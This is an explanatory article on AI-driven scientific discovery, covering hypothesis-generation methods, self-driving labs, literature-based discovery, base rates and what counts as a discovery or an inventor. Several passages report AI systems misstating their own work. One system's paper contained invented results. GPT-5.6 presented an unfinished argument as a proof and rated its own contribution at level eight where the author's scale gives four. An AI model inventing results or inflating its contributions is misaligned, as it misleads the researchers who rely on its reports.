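# AI-driven scientific discovery: its record against human-led research, and what counts as a discovery

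## How machines generate scientific hypotheses

AI-driven scientific discovery is the use of artificial intelligence for work that scientists otherwise do themselves, particularly deciding what to test. Hypothesis generation means proposing a testable claim or candidate, such as that a compound kills a bacterium, that a crystal is stable, or that a formula fits a set of measurements. Testing the proposal is a separate step that requires an experiment, an observation or a proof. Whether a proposal that passes its test counts as a discovery, and as the machine's, also depends on whether it was new, whether it matters, whether anyone can explain it, and how much of the work people did.

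The practice is about sixty years old. In 1965 the geneticist Joshua Lederberg and the computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum began work at Stanford on DENDRAL, a program that inferred the structure of molecules from mass spectra, which are records of the fragments a molecule breaks into. *A Brief History of AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) follows the line from there to BACON, a program that rediscovered the ideal gas law and Kepler's third law from data, and to Adam, a robot that in 2009 formed hypotheses about yeast genes and ran the experiments to test them. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, calls Adam the first machine to make novel discoveries through cycles of hypothesis and physical experiment. (King led the group that built it.)

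### Four ways of proposing

The simplest method ranks an existing list, such as a library of compounds that a laboratory can buy. Researchers measure a property of a few hundred or a few thousand entries and train a model to predict that property from structure. They then run the model on the unmeasured entries and send those with the highest predicted scores to the laboratory. Chemists were doing this with ordinary regression and random forests long before deep learning. GNoME does it with a neural network, predicting whether each of millions of candidate inorganic crystals is stable. Even an extremely accurate predictor depends on people, who, as King points out, choose the problem, the training data and the measure of success.

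A generative model produces candidates that are not on any existing list. One common type is the diffusion model. In training, software adds noise to known structures step by step until nothing recognisable remains, and a neural network learns to reverse the steps. To generate a new protein or crystal, researchers start the network from pure noise, usually with a constraint such as a target to bind or elements to include, and it removes noise until a structure appears. They filter the results by computer, then make and measure a few. Protein language models also generate new proteins, but they do it by learning the statistics of natural amino-acid sequences. King cites one, ESM3, which produced a working fluorescent protein that shares only 58% of its sequence with the nearest known one.

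Another method is to search against a score. The system starts with a crude formula, computer program or experimental design, makes altered copies, scores each one automatically, keeps the better ones and repeats. BACON did a simple version of this by looking for ratios and products of measured quantities that stay constant. For the planets, such a search can stop when it finds that the cube of the distance from the sun divided by the square of the orbital period is the same for every planet. In newer systems, a language model (an AI system trained to predict text, which can also reason, write code and use tools) writes the altered copies. *HypoEvolve* (2026) lists FunSearch among the systems that evolve executable programs in this way, and *Agentic Discovery with Active Hypothesis Exploration for Visual Recognition* (2026) describes AlphaEvolve, which repeatedly modifies code and keeps the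 strong variants. This method needs a score that a computer can calculate many times. The score must also measure what the researchers care about, since the search will favour whatever scores well.

The newest method uses agents, which are language models that work over many steps with tools, alone or with other agents. A scientist states a goal in ordinary language. One agent searches the literature and drafts hypotheses, others criticise them, and a ranking step selects the best for revision before a person reads the final list. Google's AI co-scientist ranks its hypotheses with Elo ratings, a system from chess. A model compares two hypotheses and picks a winner, which takes points from the loser, and takes more if the loser had the higher rating. The ratings therefore reflect the model's choices, which may or may not favour true hypotheses. King regards this as the main weakness of language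 models as a source of hypotheses, because fluent wording is only weakly connected to truth.

Agents can also start from data. In *Accelerating Social Science Research via Agentic Hypothesization and Experimentation* (2026), a generator agent receives a summary of a dataset (its columns, their distributions, some sample rows) and a description of the tests that a second agent can run. The paper treats each proposal *H* as a draw from *q(H)*, the implicit distribution over hypotheses that the model acquired in training. This distribution favours hypotheses that look plausible given the literature. Drawing from *q* means the system doesn't have to enumerate every possible hypothesis, most of which are silly, but it also pulls proposals towards what researchers in the field already half believe. Models trained on the same literature may miss the same hypotheses, so adding more agents does not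 necessarily add variety.

### A laboratory loop

Any of these methods can be used in a loop, where the result of one experiment shapes the next proposal. A self-driving laboratory runs this loop by machine. *A Physical Testbed for Self-Driving Laboratories* (Qin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes one that is about as simple as possible, in which a robot mixes red, yellow and blue food colouring with water until the mixture matches a target colour.

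In each round, a program with access to the record of all previous mixtures and their measurements picks four volumes that add up to 250 microlitres. The robot pipettes them into a small well and mixes them, and a plate reader measures how much light the mixture absorbs at three wavelengths. The software calculates the distance between those three numbers and the target's, then adds the result to the record. The robot completed 48 rounds in about four hours without human intervention.

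The team tried two programs for choosing the next mixture. One was Bayesian optimisation, the usual method in such laboratories. After 12 random mixtures, it fits a statistical model that gives a predicted score and an uncertainty for every untried mixture *x*. It then picks the mixture with the largest expected improvement, E[max(0, *f(x)* − *f*\*)], where *f(x)* is the uncertain score of *x* and *f*\* is the best score so far. A mixture can be picked because its predicted score is high or because its uncertainty is large. The other program was a language-model agent, Claude Opus 5. The team showed it only variables called x and y so that it could not use knowledge about colour. It started with equal parts of every liquid, then tried each liquid alone, then wrote code to fit curves to the readings.

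The agent matched the three targets in 10, 23 and 11 rounds. Bayesian optimisation needed 21 and 34 rounds for the first two and failed to match the third. This is weak evidence, since each program had only one run per target. Bayesian optimisation is also designed to try random mixtures for its first 12 rounds, and the agent matched two of its targets within that many. Some of the gap probably comes from this difference and not from better reasoning later on. The experiment does show clearly what a loop is, and that a loop can run with very little hypothesis, since neither program had to explain why dyes absorb light. Adam, by contrast, held competing explanations of what particular yeast genes do, gave each a probability, and chose experiments that would distinguish between them.

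### Fish oil and Raynaud's disease

The best-known example of deriving a hypothesis from the literature predates these agents. In 1986 Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, proposed that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's disease, in which the small blood vessels of the fingers and toes close up, typically in the cold. No publication had connected fish oil with the disease.

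The reasoning is that if A affects B, and B affects C, then A may affect C. *EpiphaNet*, a paper on a later tool of this kind, describes the steps. A few articles on Raynaud's (C) reported that patients' blood is unusually viscous and their red cells unusually stiff (B). Articles on blood viscosity that never mention Raynaud's reported that dietary fish oil (A) makes blood less viscous and red cells more flexible. The two groups of researchers did not cite each other, so possibly nobody had connected the findings. Swanson and Smalheiser (1996), in *Undiscovered Public Knowledge*, say the purpose is to draw attention to "an apparently unnoticed association that may be worth investigating", and they do not regard the chain as proof. A may well affect B too weakly to make any difference to C, or B may be a symptom of C and not a cause.

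*A systematic review on literature-based discovery workflow* reports that Swanson analysed the titles by hand, although later accounts sometimes credit the find to software. This fits Swanson and Smalheiser's own chronology, which dates the outline that led to their program, Arrowsmith, to 1991. Arrowsmith took two sets of article titles and listed the words they shared, excluding about 5,000 uninformative words. A subject expert still had to decide which shared words were meaningful.

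DiGiacomo, Kremer and Shah (1989) soon tested the hypothesis in *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon*. They gave 32 patients twelve capsules a day of either fish oil or olive oil, without patients or doctors knowing which. After six weeks, the median time before an attack under cold exposure had risen from 31 to 47 minutes in the fish-oil group. Among patients with primary Raynaud's (the form without an underlying disease), the researchers could no longer provoke an attack in 5 of 11 on fish oil, compared with 1 of 9 on olive oil. Patients with the secondary form did not benefit. The abstract gives the effect of omega-3 fatty acids on blood vessels as the reason for the trial and does not mention Swanson, so it is not clear that his hypothesis led to it.

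Swanson and Smalheiser count the case as a successful prediction, which seems fair given the evidence in 1996. Later evidence is weaker than the case's fame suggests. *The efficacy of complementary and alternative medicine* (2009), a meta-analysis of treatments for Raynaud's, identified three randomised trials of essential fatty acids. It found no significant benefit from any of the nutritional supplements it examined, though it rated most of the trials as poor. Medical hypotheses often have a small, partly positive trial followed by inconclusive research, whether a person or a machine proposed them.

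Another difficulty is that repeating the search by computer produces many candidates besides fish oil. Wren (2004), in *Extending the mutual information measure to rank inferred literature relationships*, argues that almost any term connects to almost any other through some intermediate, so finding indirect links is trivial and choosing among them is the real problem. Wren built a network of terms that occur together in nearly 13 million medical abstracts and ranked everything that shared links with Raynaud's. Fish oil came 1,025th. *Enhancing the accuracy of knowledge discovery* used only records from before 1986 and ranked fish oil higher, at 128th by one rule and 45th after a trained classifier and a filter on types of concept had removed most of the linking terms.

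### Why proposing is cheap and testing is dear

Suppose a laboratory has 10,000 candidates, of which 1% are good, and a predictor that catches 90% of the good ones and wrongly passes 5% of the bad ones. The numbers are invented, but many laboratories would be glad to have such a predictor.

| | Good | Bad | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Predictor passes | 90 | 495 | 585 |
| Predictor rejects | 10 | 9,405 | 9,415 |
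| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Of the 585 picks, 90 are good, or about 15%. The other 85% are bad, but they look good until someone tests them. Bad candidates outnumber good ones by 99 to 1, so a small error rate among the bad produces more picks than a high success rate among the good. In general, if *p* is the share of candidates that are good, *s* the share of good ones the predictor picks and *f* the share of bad ones it picks, the share of picks that are good is *sp* / (*sp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

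By the same formula, reducing false passes helps more than catching more good candidates. Cutting the false passes from 5% to 1% raises the share of good picks from 15% to 48%, while catching every good candidate instead of 90% raises it only to 17%. If good candidates are ten times rarer, at one in a thousand, less than 2% of the original predictor's picks are good. This matters particularly for open-ended hypotheses, because nobody knows *p* for them and it may be very low.

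The cost of generating more candidate hypotheses keeps falling. According to *A Brief History of AI for Scientific Discovery*, in 2024 The AI Scientist, a system from the Tokyo company Sakana AI, wrote a complete machine-learning paper in twelve minutes for about fifteen dollars, though the paper included citation errors and invented results. More thorough systems use more computation. In the benchmark *From Scientific Observations to Mechanisms* (2026), a search system called AutoDiscovery made an average of 111.6 model calls per task. Those calls take only computer time, whereas the fish-oil trial took 32 patients and 17 weeks to test one idea, and 585 trials of that size would need 18,720 patients. A dye-mixing test takes only five minutes, which helps explain why self-driving laboratories have spread first where a robot can make and measure a sample quickly.

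### What "human-led research" can mean

A hit rate is the share of tested candidates that pass a stated experimental threshold. Whether a 15% hit rate is good depends on what the laboratory would have tested otherwise, and "human-led research" can mean several quite different alternatives.

The weakest baseline is chance. A random draw of 585 candidates from the list above would contain about six good ones, while the predictor found 90, about fifteen times as many. A second baseline is a simple algorithm, such as sorting compounds by their resemblance to a known drug. A third is the field's standard screen, such as running a whole compound library through one assay. A fourth is an expert who picks candidates by judgement, with the same information and budget. If 12% of a chemist's picks were good, the same predictor would do about 1.3 times better than the chemist.

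Published comparisons tend to test machines against methods that are easy to beat. *Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs* (Adesiji, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found 111 studies of self-driving laboratories, only 40% of which compared performance with any reference. The usual measure is the acceleration factor, the number of experiments the reference method needs to reach a given result divided by the number the machine needs. The median was 6, but the most common reference was random sampling. Other studies used an evenly spaced grid of experiments or another algorithm. Few used human-directed sampling, which the review calls the state of the art outside self-driving laboratories, because it takes people's time and two experts may choose very different experiments.

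Random sampling is at least a baseline that anyone can calculate. If *F(y)* is the share of all possible experiments that score below *y*, the typical best result *y* after *n* random tries satisfies *F(y)*ⁿ = 1/2. Ten tries will typically find something better than 93% of the space, and a hundred tries something better than 99.3%. It is therefore hard to beat chance by much when good results are common. When they are rare, a program may beat chance by a large factor and still do no better than any competent chemist would. Qin and colleagues report that their dye-mixing agent needed up to 52% fewer rounds than Bayesian optimisation, but neither program was compared with a person.

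## What counts as a discovery

A hit rate describes how well a method performs overall, but announcements usually present a single hit as a discovery. A discovery claim is a public statement that a named finding is new, true and owed to a named person or system, and it can be right in one part and wrong in another. People have also disagreed about what the word "discovery" covers since long before anyone credited machines with one.

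### Kuhn on the discovery of oxygen

The historian and philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn gave the best-known account of discovery, published in 1962 as an article in *Science* and as a chapter of *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*. In the chapter, *Anomaly and the Emergence of Scientific Discoveries*, Kuhn asks who discovered oxygen and when, and concludes that the question has no answer of the kind people expect.

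Three chemists have a claim to the discovery of oxygen. Carl Scheele was the first to prepare a fairly pure sample, but he published only after others had announced the gas. Joseph Priestley collected it from heated red oxide of mercury in 1774 and took it for nitrous oxide, which he already knew. A year later, after more tests, he decided it was common air with less than the usual amount of phlogiston, a substance chemists then believed was released by burning. Antoine Lavoisier, possibly on a hint from Priestley, also heated the oxide and reported in 1775 that the gas was air itself, only purer. By 1777 he had concluded that it was a distinct gas and one of the two main constituents of the atmosphere, which Priestley never accepted.

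Kuhn argues that discovering a new sort of thing involves "recognizing both that something is and what it is". This takes time, and different people may do different parts of it. His example is oxygen. If having the gas in a vessel were enough, everyone who ever bottled air would have discovered it. Requiring a correct understanding would rule out even Lavoisier in 1777, because he believed to the end of his life that oxygen was a "principle of acidity" which became a gas by uniting with caloric, the supposed matter of heat. Chemists kept the idea of caloric until the 1860s. One can safely say that nobody had discovered oxygen before 1774 and that somebody had by about 1777, but any more exact date is arbitrary.

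Kuhn allows an exception, which probably covers most of what machines have found so far. When scientists already have the right categories, they can recognise at once that something exists and what it is. Nineteenth-century chemists could do this when they filled gaps in the periodic table. The same applies to programs that rank candidate crystals, because researchers already know what a stable crystal would be. Such findings are easier to date and attribute, but less surprising. Chemists greeted new elements with congratulations, whereas X-rays came as a shock, and Lord Kelvin at first called them a hoax.

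The oxygen case also shows how a standard test can hide something new. To measure the "goodness" of air, chemists mixed two volumes of a gas with one volume of nitric oxide over water and measured what remained. Common air left about one volume, and they expected any other gas to leave more. Oxygen also left about one volume, so both Priestley and Lavoisier took it for a form of air. Much later, and partly by accident, Priestley tried four times as much nitric oxide and found almost nothing left. The test worked well for known gases, but chemists would not have read any of its results as a sign of an unknown one. A program that uses a fixed score to guide its search has the same weakness if its designers based the score on what the field expects.

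Later historians have gone further than Kuhn. Schaffer, writing about late eighteenth-century natural philosophy, treats discovery as a status that a research community grants to an event, often in retrospect. On this view, a company that announces a finding is only proposing it as a discovery, and the field may take years to decide whether it is one. This doesn't make the decision arbitrary, because the community gives reasons that others can examine one at a time.

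### Where an idea comes from and whether it is right

For much of the twentieth century, most philosophers of science would have considered the origin of an idea irrelevant to its merit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Discovery* traces this view to a distinction, often associated with Hans Reichenbach, between the context of discovery (how someone came to think of a hypothesis) and the context of justification (what supports it). Karl Popper left the first to psychologists and held that logic concerns only whether a statement can be tested and how it fares. On this view, a hypothesis from a language model should be judged by the same standards as one from a scientist.

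Arguments about AI are easier to sort out when the question of whether a hypothesis is justified is kept separate from the question of who or what proposed it. Trials on patients can test whether fish oil helps people with Raynaud's disease, and the answer does not depend on whether software proposed the idea. Whether software did propose it is a historical question that trials cannot settle. Announcements often confuse the two questions and treat evidence that a molecule works as evidence that a machine is creative.

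Popper thought that nobody could write down a logical method for having new ideas. BACON, a program that recovered Kepler's third law from planetary data, looks like a counterexample, but critics replied that people had chosen the relevant data and told the program what form of law to look for. This objection is weaker against agents that search the literature and pick their own variables, though people still usually set the goal.

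People who agree on the facts of a case can still disagree about whether an AI system made a discovery, partly because the word has more than one meaning. In 1840 William Whewell divided discovery into a "happy thought", the work of developing the thought so that it binds known facts together, and the testing of the result. Many later philosophers used the word only for the thought, or for the thought and its early development. A system that proposes a correct hypothesis, which a laboratory then confirms, has made a discovery in the narrow sense but only part of one in Whewell's.

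### Five criteria

Most disputes about particular claims concern novelty, validity, significance, explanation or the machine's contribution, and a finding can meet any four of these criteria without meeting the fifth.

A project in theoretical physics is a good source of examples because its author published the entire 154-page conversation with the machine. For *A Human–AI Theorem Connecting Spontaneous and Field-Induced Mechanisms of Collective Behavior*, Yin (2026) worked with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 on chains of spins, which are small magnets that can each point in any direction. In one standard model, every spin interacts with its nearest neighbour and the next one along. In a simpler model, every spin interacts only with its nearest neighbour and an external field. The theorem establishes that the first model is the second written in different variables.

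The proof describes each spin in a set of axes that turns along the chain, so that the previous spin always lies along the *z*-axis. If *σ*ᵢ is the direction of spin *S*ᵢ₊₁ in those axes, then

*S*ᵢ · *S*ᵢ₊₁ = *z* · *σ*ᵢ and *S*ᵢ · *S*ᵢ₊₂ = *σ*ᵢ · *σ*ᵢ₊₁.

The energy of the complicated chain depends only on the two products on the left. On the right, the first product has become an interaction with a fixed direction, as in a field, and the second an interaction between neighbours. In 1990 two physicists had argued that no one could derive such a mapping directly for three-dimensional spins, because the result of successive rotations in three dimensions depends on their order. The model avoided this problem by turning the axes with reflections, whose symmetry keeps the order from causing trouble.

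**Novelty** means that the finding was not known before, and a claim of novelty must specify who didn't know it. The psychologist Margaret Boden distinguishes what is new to a particular person from what is new in history, but claims about AI need a finer distinction.

| New to | How to check | Why the check may fail |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The system | Search its training data, its prompt and the files it received | Companies keep training data private, and the answer may be there in another language or notation |
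| Its user | Ask the user | The user may not know the literature |
| The published record | Search papers, patents and databases | Earlier authors may have used different terms |
| Everyone | No complete check exists | Someone may have the result in a drawer, as Scheele did |

A result can be new in one of these senses and old in another. BACON's law was new to the program but had been known for centuries. If a model trained on private documents repeated an unpublished result from them, the result would be new to the published record but not to the model. Yin cites Google's AI co-scientist, which gave its top rank to a mechanism of gene transfer in bacteria that a laboratory had spent years establishing but had not yet published.

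In Yin's transcript, the model worked out, without being asked, a construction for three-dimensional spins from the angles between successive spins. The construction was correct and useful, and the geometry explained it. The model treated it as a discovery, but it was clearly not novel, because physicists had already published it.

**Validity** means that the finding is true by its field's standard of proof. Lavoisier's principle of acidity was new and important and explained a good deal of chemistry, but it was false. In a subtler case, GPT-5.6 rebuilt the angle construction and presented it as the direct derivation that the 1990 paper had ruled out. Such a derivation would have been new, important and the machine's own work, but the argument was not yet a proof. The conclusion later turned out to be true, but a mathematical statement remains a conjecture until its proof is complete.

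**Significance** means that the finding matters to the field or has a practical use. The robot that mixed food colouring found recipes that lack significance because nobody needs them. They were correct, though, and probably nobody had written them down before. A program chose every step, and anyone who knows how dyes absorb light can explain the recipes.

It is harder to say how much a finding must matter. Kuhn observed that scientists value a new phenomenon by how badly it upsets their expectations. By that measure, Jedlička's *Quo Vadis?* (2026) concluded in the middle of that year that AI systems had not yet produced a discovery that changed a field's basic framework, and that their greatest successes had come on specific problems that people had already posed. Nearly all human research would fail the same test, so it makes more sense to ask how significant a finding is than to reserve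 the word "discovery" for work like Lavoisier's.

**Explanation** means that someone can say why the finding holds or what the thing found does. In 1964 Arno Penzias and Robert Wilson picked up a weak signal in a horn antenna that they could not explain. *Discoveries and explanations*, in Physics Today, recounts that they understood the signal only when they learned that a team at Princeton was looking for radiation left over from the early universe. The two groups published side by side in 1965. In Kuhn's terms, Penzias and Wilson knew that something was there, and the Princeton team knew what it was. People still call the detection a discovery, so the explanation can come later and from someone else. But until it came, not even Penzias and Wilson could tell that the signal mattered. An unexplained prediction from a neural network may likewise be important without anyone being able to tell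 yet.

**Machine contribution** concerns which steps the AI system did and which steps people did. The last extension of Yin's theorem, which allows the interactions to vary along the chain, is new, proved and useful for real materials. It is also easy to explain, because Yin, rather than the model, noticed that the proof never uses the assumption that the interactions are all alike.

Yin grades machine contributions on nine levels. In the lowest five, the person already has a route to the solution and the machine speeds up the work. In the top four, the person had found no workable route. The model rated one of its own early contributions at level eight, but under Yin's definitions it is level four. Yin gives the reflection proof level nine. A stricter judge might not, because the model had been told, in the message just before the proof, that a clean geometric derivation existed for three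 kinds of spin and seemed to hold in any number of dimensions. Yin replies that part of this message, the idea that the mapping holds for arbitrary interactions, had come from the model earlier. Readers can dispute the grade only because Yin published the conversation. Jedlička reports a dispute over the AI co-scientist's proposals for leukaemia drugs. The chemist Derek Lowe argues that people did more of the framing and selection than the paper acknowledges, and that the supposedly new approach was not new.

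### Standards of validity by field

Fields differ greatly in what they require before they accept a result.

| Field | Usual standard | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Materials | Researchers make the compound, solve its structure and find no match in databases of known compounds | Whether they interpreted the measurements correctly |
| Medicine | A controlled trial shows a benefit over a placebo or an existing treatment | Whether the benefit recurs in other patients |
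| Experimental physics | A signal stands out from the background by a set margin | Whether the instrument has an unnoticed fault |
| Theoretical physics | Other physicists can repeat the derivation | Whether its assumptions hold in nature |
| Mathematics | Experts or a proof-checking program accept a proof | Whether the theorem matters |

The time needed to check a result varies just as much. Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026) note in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* that proof-checking software accepts or rejects an argument within seconds. A quantum-mechanical calculation of a crystal's stability takes hours and gives only a proxy. Trying to make the crystal can take months, and someone must then interpret the result. This is why they limit their case against autonomous AI scientists to the natural sciences and do not dispute claims of autonomous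 discovery in mathematics.

Machines also change how many hypotheses are tested, and statistical standards depend on that number. Particle physicists usually require a signal five standard deviations above the background, which chance alone would produce about once in 3.5 million tries. Medical trials commonly accept a result that chance alone would produce one time in twenty. If a system tests *N* false hypotheses at a threshold that lets through a fraction *α*, about *Nα* of them will pass. A thousand false hypotheses therefore produce about 50 apparent successes at one in twenty, and almost certainly none at five standard deviations.

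A common correction is to divide the significance threshold by the number of tests, but readers can't know that number if a paper reports only the successes. Bisht and colleagues propose that AI systems register each hypothesis in a public repository before any simulation or experiment begins, as researchers already must for clinical trials. Software could do this automatically, so it would add little work. They admit that the difficulty would be getting everyone to agree to it.

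### Discoverer or instrument

Researchers have traditionally credited discoveries made with a computer to the people who used it, just as astronomers do not credit a comet to the telescope. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to work through the cases in their 1977 proof that four colours are enough for any map, and mathematicians credit the theorem to them.

People who would treat today's systems in the same way point to who chose the problem, the data and the measure of success. King makes this point about predictors, and Bisht and colleagues make it about the usual examples of AI discovery, including a drug candidate for an eye disease and millions of predicted crystals. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, answered a question that scientists had formally stated fifty years before. Bisht and colleagues accept that AI is already useful as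 a "co-scientist" but doubt that larger models will remove the need for people. Published papers leave out failed experiments and the craft knowledge of laboratories, so models trained on papers lack this information. Training on human preferences further biases a model towards what the field already believes.

In one experiment testing the tendency towards consensus, 12 models from four providers were given the text of 102 papers in materials science and biology, and each proposed ten new hypotheses per paper. Software then scored how similar the hypotheses were in meaning, with 1 as the maximum. On the materials papers, models from different providers scored 0.64, compared with 0.72 for repeated answers from a single model. The figures for biology were 0.69 and 0.76. Taking ten hypotheses from ten models instead of from one raised the effective number of distinct ideas only from 2.9 to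 3.6 in materials and from 2.6 to 3.1 in biology. Any two sensible extensions of the same paper will have a lot in common, however, and the experiment did not include people, so it cannot show how much more varied ten scientists' hypotheses might have been.

If discoverers had to choose their own problems, many doctoral students would not qualify. They often receive the problem, the data and the measure of success from a supervisor, and still get the credit for solving it. Language models also differ from telescopes in that they propose explanations. Jedlička thinks it is becoming hard to distinguish between tool, collaborator and discoverer, since a scientist's part can now be limited to stating a goal, prompting the system and supervising it. In May 2026 a general-purpose OpenAI model settled the planar unit-distance problem, a well-known geometry problem posed by Paul Erdős. Yin notes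 that it did so without the constant human intervention of earlier collaborations. A person who settled the problem that way would get credit for the discovery even though Erdős had posed it.

Bisht and colleagues address the related objection that human scientists are also biased and often wrong. They say the proper comparison is with science as a whole, where rivals criticise and repeat each other's work. Models that all reason alike would not correct each other this way. This is a good argument against leaving science to machines alone, but it has less bearing on who deserves credit for a particular result, since individual scientists also depend on others to catch their mistakes.

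Posing a problem is a better test of independence than solving one, and in Yin's project a model did both. While working on a standard form of the spin problem, it suggested, unprompted, that the result held for arbitrary interactions, which Yin had not considered. It then proved this and ran its own numerical check, which agreed to about fifteen decimal places. This is a single case, and generalising a problem already under discussion is easier than finding a new subject.

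AI agents did less well in a controlled experiment. Cang (2026), in *Asking the right question is key to AI discovery*, asked two agents, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1-Sol, to find the equation behind a synthetic system in 12 rounds, choosing two measurements in each. The true curve was smooth except for a narrow peak, which covered 7% of the range of one variable and did not show in the starting data. Random measurements would have landed in the peak region at least once in 82% of trials (1 − 0.93²⁴). Sonnet's did so in 19 of 32 trials (59%) and GPT's in only one. Sonnet recovered the full equation in 7 trials and GPT in none.

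The cause resembles the nitric oxide test. In each round, software ranked the candidate equations by *χ*² + *k* ln *N*, with the lowest score ranked best. Here *χ*² measures the misfit, *k* is the number of adjustable parameters and *N* is the number of measurements. With no measurement inside the peak, adding a peak to the equation raised *k* without reducing the misfit, so smooth curves ranked best. These curves agreed across the unmeasured gap and differed mainly near one end of the range. GPT kept measuring where they differed, which is normally good practice, so it almost never measured inside the peak.

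Sonnet found the right equation in all 10 trials in which it measured at three or more places inside the peak. The agents seem to have been better at explaining an anomaly than at looking for one. Their weakness in searching may be easy to fix. A simple rule of always measuring the middle of the widest gap reached the peak region in all 32 trials, although the relevant variable had already been identified for it. Neither agent could run code, and no human scientists took the test.

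A different objection, from Mossel's *The Refutability Gap* (2026), is that outsiders have no way to prove many of these claims wrong. Mossel argues that a discovery attributed to an AI system should count as scientifically valid only if four things are public: the training code, the training data in searchable form, the model's architecture and weights, and the full log of prompts and responses. Readers need the data to check whether the model found the result or reproduced it from its training data, and the log to check how much of the answer the prompts supplied. Companies also keep updating their models, so even the original team may be unable to repeat its experiment. Mossel also wants reports of failed attempts and an estimate of what the same researchers would have achieved without the AI.

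These demands suit claims about the machine better than claims about the finding. Anyone can check a proof without knowing what is in the model's weights. Journals cannot search a human mathematician's memory either, and they ask only whether a result is new to the published record. Mossel mixes up the two kinds of claim in one of his examples. He lists AlphaTensor, a DeepMind system that found faster ways to multiply matrices, among supposed discoveries that proved to be less than new, because later researchers found some of its algorithms with standard search methods. Their work suggests that AlphaTensor was not necessary for finding those algorithms, but it does not show that anyone had them earlier. The case for publishing logs is much stronger, because it takes little effort and was enough to let people debate Yin's claims even though GPT-5.6's training data and weights are not public.

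People who expect machines to make great discoveries also have reason to want strict standards now. Critics can put even a genuine success down to luck, selection or hidden help unless the team registered its hypothesis and criteria for success before the experiment and kept a full log.

However, it would be a mistake to reject findings just because they seem implausible. In 1982 Dan Shechtman saw a diffraction pattern with a fivefold symmetry that crystallographers considered impossible. He faced hostility for years before winning a Nobel Prize in 2011. Jedlička worries that scientists may dismiss sound machine findings as hallucinations for similar reasons. The standards also need to stay fixed, because if a sceptic adds a new requirement after every success, nobody can refute the sceptic's claim either.

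### What patent law requires of an inventor

Patent offices have to settle the question because every application must name an inventor. The US statute defines an inventor as the individual who "invented or discovered the subject matter of the invention", a definition the US Patent and Trademark Office quoted in its November 2025 notice of a policy change. A federal appeals court ruled in *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022) that only a natural person qualifies.

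The legal test for inventorship is conception. The USPTO's *Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2025) follows the courts in defining this as forming in one's mind "a definite and permanent idea of the complete and operative invention". The person must have the solution so clearly in mind that someone with ordinary skill could carry it out without extensive research, so a general goal or research plan is not enough. This is close to Kuhn's requirement that a discoverer know what the thing is, which Priestley would have had trouble meeting because he isolated oxygen but misidentified it.

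The office's earlier guidance, from February 2024, applied the test for joint inventors to people who worked with AI. Under that test, a person must contribute significantly to the invention as a whole and do more than explain what the field already knew. The office withdrew this approach in its 2025 guidance on the grounds that an AI system is not a person, so one person working with AI raises no question of joint invention. Under the new guidance, the only issue is whether that person conceived the invention. The joint-inventor test still applies when several people work together. A US application cannot claim priority from a foreign application that names an AI tool as the sole inventor. AIPPI, an international association for intellectual property, also holds that AI systems cannot be inventors, according to its *USPTO issues new inventorship guidance for AI assisted inventions*.

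The guidance classes AI systems with laboratory equipment and databases, but it also acknowledges that they may "generate ideas". Inventorship is hardest to decide when a model produces a complete molecule and a chemist only recognises its value. Mondaq's *USPTO issues superseding guidance on inventorship for AI assisted inventions*, a legal commentary, suggests that recognising and pursuing a valuable output may now be enough to make the chemist an inventor. On a stricter reading of conception, the molecule has no inventor and cannot be patented. Examiners may not often have to choose between these readings, since the office generally presumes that the people named on an application are the true inventors. A company therefore has good reason to emphasise the chemist's contribution in its patent application, even if it publicly credits the AI.

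## Experts compare AI hypotheses with human ones

A chemist who picks a promising molecule from a model's output is judging an idea before anyone has tested it. Researchers have studied such judgements by asking experts to rate ideas from language models, sometimes alongside ideas from people. These ratings show how promising an idea looks to experts, but a promising idea can still be wrong.

### A blinded comparison in 2024

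In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) ran the first large expert comparison of AI and human research ideas. They recruited 49 researchers in natural language processing, the study of how computers handle text, to write one idea each. They also recruited 79 reviewers, 24 of whom had written ideas. All the ideas concerned ways of prompting language models, on seven topics such as bias, coding and mathematics. Writers had ten days and received $300, with a $1,000 bonus for the five best-rated ideas.

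The team matched each human idea with an AI idea on the same topic. An agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet searched for related papers and wrote 4,000 short ideas per topic. Software then removed near-duplicates, leaving about 200. The agent expanded these into full proposals and ranked them in a five-round tournament in which Claude chose the better proposal from each pair. Si picked the best proposals by hand for another group of AI ideas. A language model then rewrote all the human and AI proposals in the same style.

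The reviewers wrote 298 reviews without knowing where the ideas came from. The mean scores, on a scale of 1 to 10, were:

| | Human ideas | AI ideas, ranked by AI | AI ideas, picked by Si |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Novelty | 4.84 | 5.64 | 5.81 |
| Excitement | 4.55 | 5.19 | 5.46 |
| Feasibility | 6.61 | 6.34 | 6.44 |
| Expected effectiveness | 5.13 | 5.47 | 5.55 |
| Overall | 4.68 | 4.85 | 5.34 |

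The difference in novelty is unlikely to be chance. It remained when the team averaged the reviews of each idea, and also when they compared each reviewer's own scores for the two groups. The difference is moderate. If the average scores follow a bell curve, a random AI idea would score higher than a random human one on novelty about two times in three. The AI ideas scored slightly lower on feasibility, but chance could easily produce a gap that small. Later papers sometimes still report this gap as a finding. *ResearchStudio-Idea* (2026), for example, describes the AI ideas as more novel but less feasible.

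The two sides did not compete on equal terms. *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (2026) notes that the AI side generated many ideas, whereas each person contributed one. The agent's entries were roughly the top 2% to 6% of its proposals on each topic, by its own ranking. Of the 49 people, 37 thought of their idea on the spot, and on average they placed it at about the top 43% of ideas they had worked on. However, the agent's selection may have helped less than these figures suggest. When Si and colleagues checked its ranking method against the reviewers' scores, the method distinguished the best-rated ideas from the worst-rated only 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

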